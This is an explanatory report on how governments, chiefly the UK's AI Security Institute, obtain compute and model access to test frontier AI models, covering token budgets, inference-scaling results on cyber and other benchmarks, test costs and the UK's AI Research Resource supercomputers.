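# Government access to compute for testing and studying frontier AI models

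## What a government needs in order to test a frontier model itself

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are examples from autumn 2026. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and do most of the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for governments to run their own tests. Governments and other outsiders could not verify companies' in-house results, and tests that touch on national security draw on knowledge that only a government holds.

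Three public bodies do or oversee most of this work in the West. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and researches their risks. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which set out the move in *Machinery of Government changes* in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models for the federal government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

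To test a frontier model itself, a government needs computing power (compute), access to the model, and time. How much of each it needs depends on what it wants to find out.

### Testing a model and studying it

Training produces a model. A developer starts with a network of more or less random numbers, runs a vast amount of text through it, and adjusts the numbers after each batch so that the network predicts the text a little better. The final numbers are the model's weights. Whoever holds them can run the model, examine its internal workings and alter it. Inference is running the trained model. A user sends a prompt, and chips use the weights to compute an answer without changing the weights.

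Testing a finished model requires running it, which is called inference. The tester writes tasks, has the model attempt each one several times and scores the attempts. The UK government's early list of things to test included help with cybercrime and with biological or chemical weapons, harms to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. The government said in its paper that its testing institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

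The same paper also set out research into how models come to behave as they do and how to make them safer. Some of this research takes more than prompting a model and reading its answers. A researcher may want to record activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing an answer, or to fine-tune the model by training it a little further on chosen data. Both require the weights, or a service through which the developer lets outsiders work on them. Other questions require whole training runs. For example, a laboratory can study the effect of machine-written training text, one of the topics the UK government proposed, by training and comparing several small models that differ only in how much of that text their training data included.

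The two kinds of work overlap. A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still have knowledge that a determined user could extract, and fine-tuning is one way to find out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the methods that give a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. So a government that only wants a trustworthy test result may still have reason to ask for more than inference.

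### Tokens, FLOP and GPU-hours

Developers measure and price the use of a model in tokens, which are units of text, often word fragments. A hypothetical test might have 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If the model reads files, runs commands and revises its work, one attempt might use a million tokens, and the whole test a billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the test would cost $10,000.

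FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic itself: single additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference at about two per weight for each token that the model processes. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

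to train. The billion-token test on the same model takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is one thirty-thousandth of that. (Many current models use only some of their weights for any one token, and then only those weights count.)

A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a team that uses 100 chips for a day uses 2,400 GPU-hours. Public supercomputers allocate time in this unit. Chips differ in speed, so converting operations to GPU-hours requires assuming a speed. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. At that rate, the training run above takes about four million GPU-hours and the test about 140. The test would probably need several times more GPU-hours in practice, because chips that write text one token at a time are often idle until data arrives from memory.

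Even so, the gap between training and testing is enormous, which is why a state with no hope of training a frontier model can consider testing one. Testing is still expensive. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, which would pay for a thousand tests like the invented one and leave nothing for staff. Testers also can't safely save money by using fewer tokens, because small budgets understate capability. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes how capable it appears.

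### Which models a government can reach, and how deeply

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so a government can run it on its own chips, study its internals and retrain it without asking the developer.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Outsiders use the model through the developer's service, usually an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

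Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read what comes back, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The computation in between stays hidden.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. It often also lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.

White-box access lets a tester read and change a model's internal activations and decide exactly how further training alters its weights.

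Specialists define white-box access slightly differently, and the difference matters for a government. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from a London defence think tank, supported by Google, includes the weights and training data in its definition. Charnock and colleagues, who have also proposed formal levels of access for outside testers, point out that a developer can grant much of this access through an API or on its own premises without giving up control of the weights. A tester can therefore examine a model's internals in depth and still depend on the developer for access throughout the work.

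### Where the compute comes from

A government can test models on a computer it owns. When the UK founded its institute, it promised the institute priority on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. On a state-owned machine, no company can watch the test, and the developer of an open-weight model need not know that it is happening. Access can still be refused or limited from within the state, because the operator has to divide the machine's hours among many users and a ministry can change their priority. A foreign government can block the sale of chips, but it would struggle to take back chips that are already running. Owning the machine also doesn't give the government a closed model's weights, which it needs to run the model there.

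Renting chips from a cloud company is quicker than building a supercomputer, and it lets a government pay for a short period of testing without keeping the hardware afterwards. But the cloud company can turn the government away, limit the number of chips, or suspend its account for activity that looks like an attack, as a cybersecurity test may well do. The company knows who is renting, how much and for how long, and it may also be able to read the prompts, depending on the contract and how the customer encrypts the work. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have a conflict of interest, because they rent out chips while building large models themselves or holding stakes in companies that do. Whether a government rents or owns the chips, it can run a model on them only if it has access to the model's weights.

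A government usually tests a closed model through inference on servers that the developer runs or authorises. When the developer provides access directly, it can refuse, cap requests per minute, or set an end date. An early end date can severely limit testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. More compute would have let the two evaluators run their existing tests faster, but it would have helped much less with designing new tests or finding out why a test had failed.

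The developer can also see the tester's questions, because every prompt arrives on its servers, and those questions are only useful while they stay secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the US center, argues that governments need their own tests that no model has seen, since models "overfit" to tests in wide circulation. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. The developer could keep any question that reaches its servers and train on it. If the question draws on classified knowledge, the developer receives some of that knowledge too. A contract can forbid the developer to store prompts, but the tester has few ways to check that it complies.

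A developer's home government may also seek to keep a model from foreign testers. AISI says its staff have substantial computing resources and priority access to top models, but events in September 2026 showed that a state has less control over its access to models than over its computing resources. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico report that the White House wanted developers to withhold new models from the British until the US had reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the Politico report. Earlier that month, AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the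 US had the model. The director also wrote that AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Access still depended on voluntary agreements. Narayan concedes in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Isambard-AI could not have replaced the missing models.

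### Four questions about independence

Calling a test independent usually means only that someone other than the developer runs it, so it helps to ask separately who owns the hardware, who holds the weights, who pays for the tokens, and who decides what is published.

The owner of the hardware can stop a run and may be able to watch it. The holder of the weights controls which version of the model answers. A tester with its own copy knows that the model hasn't changed between tests, while a tester using an API generally has to take the developer's word for it. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication also needs lasting access to the same version, even after a newer one has come out. Whoever pays sets the token budget. If a developer donates the tokens, it decides how many attempts the model gets and how long each may run, which affects how capable the model appears.

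Publication is different because the pressure can come from the tester's own government. In November 2026 AP reported that the US center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that an arm of the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, and who owns the chips would have little effect on either outcome.

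A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. The health-security agency of a mid-sized country wants to know whether a closed model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Parliament has funded two billion tokens for the test, and a statute requires the agency to publish its findings within 60 days, so nobody can lawfully suppress the result. But the model runs on the developer's servers in another country, so the developer can read the questions, choose which version of the model answers them, and end the test early. If the agency instead had an open-weight model and its own supercomputer, but no statute requiring publication, the developer could not control the test, but a minister who disliked the result could keep it from the public.

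## How the compute budget changes what a test finds

A model working as an agent reads the task, issues a command, reads the result and issues another command, repeating this until it submits an answer or the tester's software stops it. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens it may use on one attempt. AISI counts both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, so the total climbs quickly because the model rereads its history at each step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 250 steps on a software repair test use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a step.

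A model that hits the token limit fails the attempt, and the tester can't tell from the score whether it lacked the ability or just ran out of tokens. Testers accept that risk because a limit keeps costs down and makes models easier to compare. Until recently the risk was small. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, many older agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely helped them. On cyber tasks, frontier models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

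### Seven tests with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, published a wider study in June 2026. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took five benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), with ten attempts per model at every task. In five of those attempts, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, in which models made five attempts per task and always received feedback on whether they had succeeded. The study covered twelve models in all, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

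Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt for exam questions to 100 million for a simulated attack on a company's network. No model can process that much text at once. In the main experiment, the software therefore replaced the older part of the history with a summary whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The software also let the model submit up to 999 answers, and stopped an attempt early if the model kept submitting the same one.

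The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that testers commonly use to the one AISI allowed, with both kinds of feedback combined.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Solves advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
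| TerminalBench | Works at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Responds in medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the research, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two tests when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be true, because most of that rise would occur below McFadyen and colleagues' larger starting budgets.

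On HealthBench, by contrast, the score barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and a medical conversation offers little to check. McFadyen and colleagues also say their software or the automated grader may have hidden some improvement. If AISI's explanation is right, a test of whether a model gives sound advice on growing a virus may behave more like HealthBench than like a hacking test, and a government could run it with fairly little compute. This is a guess, because the study included no test of biological misuse.

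Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. A hacker's agent finds out almost immediately whether it has broken into a machine, while a novice following a recipe for a toxin may not find out for weeks. Even the 8.3 points may overstate the models' ability, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

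A tester can also divide the same tokens among several shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 61% of questions at least once, against 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath the difference was under three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts because each attempt had too few tokens to finish a hard problem. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on a packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a lead equivalent to winning about four games in five. Three sessions beat ten short ones by even more. The best split varies with the task and the model, so a tester has to choose how to divide the token budget as well as how large to make it.

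McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testers should report a curve of success against tokens rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. On the suite of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, takes a similar view in a note but adds that a single score is fine where the curve flattens early. METR also describes a problem with reading a whole curve off one long attempt, as AISI does. An agent told it has a week's budget may begin differently from one told it has an hour's, so its results after the first hour may not match what it would have achieved on an hour's budget.

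Governments can seldom make this adjustment from published scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of test results did not disclose a token limit.

### Cyber tasks and the longest attempts

AISI has studied the effect of the budget most closely in hacking. In the March study, about 8% of tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. At that rate, a model that gained 20 points when its budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, would need a billion tokens to gain another 20.

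AISI also converts success rates into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In July, AISI reported that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, based on the smaller budget and models released since late 2024. If the larger budget made the trend 60% steeper over that whole period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

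AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, is a single long task. The agent must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, to take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished on a budget below 30 million tokens.

A cap stops the longest tasks first because longer tasks generally take more tokens. Suppose an agent needs 30 million tokens for an attack that would take a human 20 hours, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a ten-minute task takes 250,000 tokens and a two-hour task takes 3 million. Under a cap of 2.5 million, the agent has ten times what it needs for the ten-minute task and passes. It runs out shortly before the end of the two-hour task and less than a tenth of the way through the attack, but the tester sees both only as failures.

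The same rate gives a rough check on AISI's horizons. At 1.5 million tokens an hour, a cap of 2.5 million covers tasks of up to an hour and 40 minutes, close to the two-hour horizon that AISI measured, so the cap was probably holding the score down. A budget of 50 million tokens would cover about 33 hours, well above the 14-hour horizon measured, so at that budget the models' ability was probably the main limit. The comparison is loose because the rate comes from one network attack and not from the much shorter tasks used to measure the horizons.

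The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the two-hour one. METR quotes AISI as saying it kept the small cap in a recent analysis because, without it, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate its limit precisely.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AISI's jump from 2 hours to 14 is above the 2-to-30-minute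 range, so if cyber tasks behave like software tasks, it reflects a real difference in difficulty.

AISI argues that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap will hide more of what they can do over time. The evidence for this is good for hacking and mixed elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's success rose once it had begun to solve tasks. The rise was steeper in newer models on the hacking suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but showed little relation to release date on the other three benchmarks they compared. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports no consistent trend in gain per token, but it does report that the budget at which models stop improving has grown over time. The second finding matters more for testers, because a cap that was more than enough for last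 year's models may be too low for this year's.

The same token cap affects some models more than others. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on long research tasks. GPT-5.5 used an average of 3.2 million tokens per task, while a GLM model from China used 29.4 million. A cap of 10 million tokens would rarely have stopped GPT-5.5 but would have cut short many of the GLM model's attempts.

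### How many tokens a week's work takes

To set a budget for harder tests, a government needs to know how fast token use grows with the length of a task. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. It fitted a power law,

tokens = k × (human time)ᵇ,

where k is a constant and the exponent b came out between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. With b at 1, a task that takes ten times as long for a person costs ten times the tokens. With b at 0.7, it costs five times the tokens.

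In the same footnote AISI gives some round figures: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow much faster than the fitted law allows. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, while a billion tokens is a million times a thousand. The exponent that connects them is

b = log(1,000,000) / log(2,400) ≈ 1.8.

The gap remains even on a more generous reading. If a one-minute task takes 9,000 tokens and a week-long task takes exactly a billion, the exponent is still about 1.5. Counting all 168 hours of a calendar week lowers it only to about 1.3. If a one-minute task takes 9,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 gives about 22 million tokens for a task that takes a working week, and an exponent of 0.7 gives about 2 million.

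One possible reason is that the fitted law and the round figures measure different things. The law describes the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, and a typical attempt may use many times more. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because an agent can't record a success that needs more tokens than its cap allows, so the long tasks that need the most tokens never enter the data.

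Other work doesn't settle the question. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that when questions take humans ten times as long to solve, they require about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. That is steeper than AISI's fit but far below 1.8, and it concerns reasoning on single questions rather than agents carrying out tasks. AISI also promised a fuller paper, which appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, since two of its authors also worked on the June study and its subject matches. According to its abstract, success rises smoothly with the budget because each task has a fairly narrow range of token counts within which a model solves it, and a larger budget takes in more of those ranges. The abstract gives no exponent for human time.

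Until AISI publishes the details, the exponent and the round figures lead to very different budgets. If we start from the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones needed, an exponent of 1 gives 60 million tokens for a week's work, while the round figures give at least a billion.

### What one test costs

The March study allows a rough bill. AISI's average cost per attempt was around $10 at the 50-million-token limit, and the most expensive attempt cost less than $60. Testing one model on 71 tasks with five attempts at each takes 355 attempts, so the average gives

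71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550.

If every attempt cost the full $60, the bill would be $21,300. Both sums assume that prices from a subset of AISI's tasks hold for the whole suite and for newer models, and that no attempt has to be repeated because of a technical fault. They exclude the cost of staff and of the machines that host the simulated targets.

The estimate for week-long tasks assumes that there are 71 tasks, again with five attempts each, and that every attempt uses its whole budget. The $60 ceiling at 50 million tokens implies a price of at most $1.20 per million tokens. Anthropic charged far more for Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million tokens for text sent to the model and $75 for text it wrote. The implied price is lower partly because developers give large discounts on text that a model has already read. The estimate assumes that this price also holds for longer attempts.

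| Test of one model | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 355 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's present cyber tasks, average attempt | Up to 50 million | $10 | $3,550 |
| AISI's present cyber tasks, every attempt at the ceiling | 50 million | $60 | $21,300 |
| Week-long tasks, tokens in proportion to human time | 60 million | $72 | $25,560 |
| Week-long tasks, low end of AISI's "billions" | 1 billion | $1,200 | $426,000 |

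Most of the uncertainty comes from the scaling question. If a test costs $25,560, a government could test every important release several times. CAISI's $10 million a year would cover only 23 tests a year if each cost $426,000. Testing a model both with and without its safeguards would double either cost. Falling prices would lower both, but probably not for long if testers keep moving to longer tasks.

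Other testers' bills fall in the same range. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares agents on shared tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 an attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates that running everything eight times, enough to measure reliability properly, would bring the total to about $320,000. The article also reports that putting one agent through GAIA, a test of general assistants, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. For PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, the cost is about $9,500, including more than $1,300 for a second model to grade the work.

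Some of these tests also require testers to have their own chips. In MLE-Bench, the agent trains models for 75 data-science competitions, which takes 1,800 GPU-hours, not including the cost of the agent's tokens.

Spending more on a test does not always produce a better result. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. In most of the leaderboard's comparisons, setting models to reason for longer also lowered accuracy. These results show that badly chosen software can waste a large budget. They don't contradict AISI's curves, which show how one model performs with more tokens within the same software.

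Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows what a test misses when spending is capped. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each needing a proof that a computer can check. Models get one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a full run that cost roughly $20,000, and the other four models solved none.

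Epoch AI then allowed more attempts, raised the budgets and made some changes to the set-up, and GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. The successful attempts on those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the original $300 cap would have stopped them all. Total spending came to more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at the other 63 problems produced no solutions. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. By that measure, the 14 successful attempts cost almost $16,000 each, even though none cost more than $1,384 to run. A government looking for rare but dangerous abilities should likewise expect to spend most of its money on failed attempts.

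The score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The rise may be due to stronger models as well as larger budgets. Either way, a ministry that relied on the 3% score from September would have underestimated what a developer could do a few weeks later.

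### Stopping a test early

AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that makes testing cheaper by ending a test when further attempts would add little information. Testers normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task. This wastes money on tasks whose results are clear after a few attempts and may leave too little for tasks whose results are still uncertain after many.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, after each batch of results. It calculates one for each task and one for the whole group, and results on some tasks inform the estimate for the group. Sampling stops when the interval is narrow enough to meet a target the tester chose beforehand, or when it has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. When the estimated success rate is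 below 1%, the tool requires more data before stopping, because one rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find.

Suppose a tester begins with no idea of a model's success rate on either of two tasks. If the model succeeds in all ten attempts at the first task, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 72% to almost 100%. If it succeeds in three of five attempts at the second, the interval runs from about 22% to 88%. Under the first rule, with a target width of 30 points, optstop would stop testing the first task and continue with the second.

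AISI tried optstop on public benchmarks in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with three levels of performance. The tool cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* gives the design as 200 tasks with ten repeats, or 2,000 attempts, so between 60 and 860 were enough. The reduction depends on the design, as Pilditch notes. The $426,000 test above allows only five attempts at each task, and a hard task with mixed results may need all five. With a 57% reduction, that test would cost about $183,000, but AISI measured that reduction on tests with more than five times as many attempts.

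The optstop tool also can't shorten individual attempts. If a task takes a billion tokens, the first attempt costs $1,200 however many follow. The tool also can't show whether a failed attempt would have succeeded with more tokens. A model that fails 50 times at a cap of 10 million tokens has a success rate near zero at that cap, and the tool may estimate that rate very precisely. The safeguard for rare successes requires more attempts of the same length, which won't help if they are all too short.

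AISI is therefore also trying to predict the results of long attempts from shorter ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts cut off at a million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. The full test uses five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens apiece. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A government may therefore learn from a short test that a model is stronger than the last one, but not whether it can now carry out a particular attack.

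Long attempts take time as well as money. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in Epoch AI's main run took 15 and 16 hours and cost about $15 an hour. At that rate, a $1,200 attempt would last 80 hours, or more than three days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a tester could run all 355 attempts at once if the developer's servers allowed it, but if the tester found a fault in the test on the third day, there would be no time to start again.

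## The United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource and the AI Security Institute

In July 2025 the British government promised the AI Security Institute (AISI) a guaranteed share of the country's public AI supercomputers. These machines don't give AISI access to closed models, and AISI has to compete for their chips. In three months of 2026, start-ups alone requested more computing time than the largest public machine can supply in a year.

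### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers and smaller companies free computing time, mostly on two machines. The larger, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. The government paid £225 million for it, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The university runs the machine, which it built with Nvidia and the computer maker HPE.

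Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has about a thousand Intel chips. WiredGov, which republishes official announcements, reports that Dawn supports more than 350 projects. In January 2026 the government set aside £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful.

AIRR has been tied to AI safety from the start. Ministers raised its initial budget from £100 million to £300 million on the opening day of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. UKRI now expects investment in the two machines to pass £350 million by 2030.

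Isambard-AI is the UK's most powerful public computing facility, but small by industry standards. Nvidia rates each GH200 chip at up to one kilowatt, so Isambard-AI's chips draw at most about 5.4 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The government wants each of its AI Growth Zones, sites for large private data centres, to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, more than 90 times as much.

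The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion to expanding AIRR twentyfold, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If Isambard-AI supplied the whole 2025 figure, each of its chips would perform about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly ten times the sustained speed assumed earlier for training, because the official figure is a theoretical peak for very low-precision arithmetic.

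At the slower speed, all of Isambard-AI would need about a month to train the earlier example, a model with 100 billion weights. AISI could therefore train small models on a modest part of the machine, but a run of that size would shut out every other user for about a month.

Spending on the expansion will rise gradually and should pass £300 million a year only in 2029. The government also plans to rent some of the new capacity from cloud companies, particularly for inference, and to let private partners design, build and possibly operate new supercomputers, though it says it will keep strategic control of these. But a private operator might see who was using the machine and for how long, as a cloud company can, so AISI would lose some of the privacy that a state-owned machine offers.

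A later UK government plan, set out in *A decisive shift to power British AI*, includes £400 million to equip the UK's AI supercomputer with newer chips. The government earmarked £150 million of this for inference chips, to be bought in summer 2026. These chips would suit AISI's testing, but the government's stated aim was to create demand for British chip firms.

### Who gets the hours

AIRR has three broad tracks. The general track offers short allocations with a fairly simple application, and newcomers usually start with its gateway route. The science track runs competitions linked to the government's AI for Science strategy. The third track reserves capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund that backs British AI companies.

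The first science competition, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), offered each project between 200,000 and a million GPU-hours. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) widened the range to between 50,000 and 1.4 million, for use over six or twelve months. Over a year, 1.4 million GPU-hours is enough to run 160 chips continuously, and 50,000 is enough for about six. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest.

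Independent specialists judged the 2025 proposals. In 2026 applicants had to review up to five of one another's proposals, and the organisers used the reviews to sort the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals have priority, with a partial lottery if there are too few hours for all of them, and middle-tier proposals may also get time through a lottery. Applications closed on 17 July, and no project could start before 24 August. That timetable may suit a planned study, but it is too slow for an outside team that wants to test a model due for release the following week.

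Start-ups apply through the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support them. Each successful company can receive up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The first six to receive time work on problems that include designing microbes, studying disease and writing software. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the three months since launch. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran for every hour of a year, the machine would supply

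5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours.

The start-ups had therefore asked for the equivalent of the whole machine for about 17 months.

| Claim on AIRR | GPU-hours | Share of one year of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single project in the 2026 science call | 1.4 million | 3% |
| First six start-ups, if each received the maximum | 6 million | 13% |
| All projects in the 2026 science call | 8 million | 17% |
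| Start-ups' requests over three months | More than 67 million | More than 140% |
| AISI's guaranteed share | Not published | Unknown |

Requests are a poor measure of need, because the time is free and companies have good reason to ask for plenty. But a real machine also loses time to maintenance and gaps between jobs, so it can't deliver all 47.7 million hours. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute for start-ups. Its announcement doesn't give the size of the allocation before or after, so it's hard to tell how much is left for everyone else.

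Neither science competition lists safety research as a priority. The 2026 priorities are materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The last includes new algorithms and software tools, so a proposal on detecting deception in AI models might qualify. However, reviewers score proposals partly on their fit with the priorities, and a university team proposing to study dangerous behaviour in models would compete with teams that promise new drugs or materials.

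UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade can pause projects in the 2026 call to make room for "urgent national requirements". The roadmap gives public health threats and security scenarios as examples of emergencies in which the government would use AIRR. The sudden release of a dangerous open-weight model could plausibly count. AISI might then gain computing hours that would otherwise have gone to scientists, but it would first have to persuade another department that the need was urgent.

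### AISI's guaranteed share and its budget

In the roadmap, the government promised to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. AISI was to use its share to evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find their weaknesses) and analyse frontier risks. It would decide for itself how to divide the time among its projects. The government reasoned that AISI has to work independently and at scale, which requires reliable computers in trusted environments.

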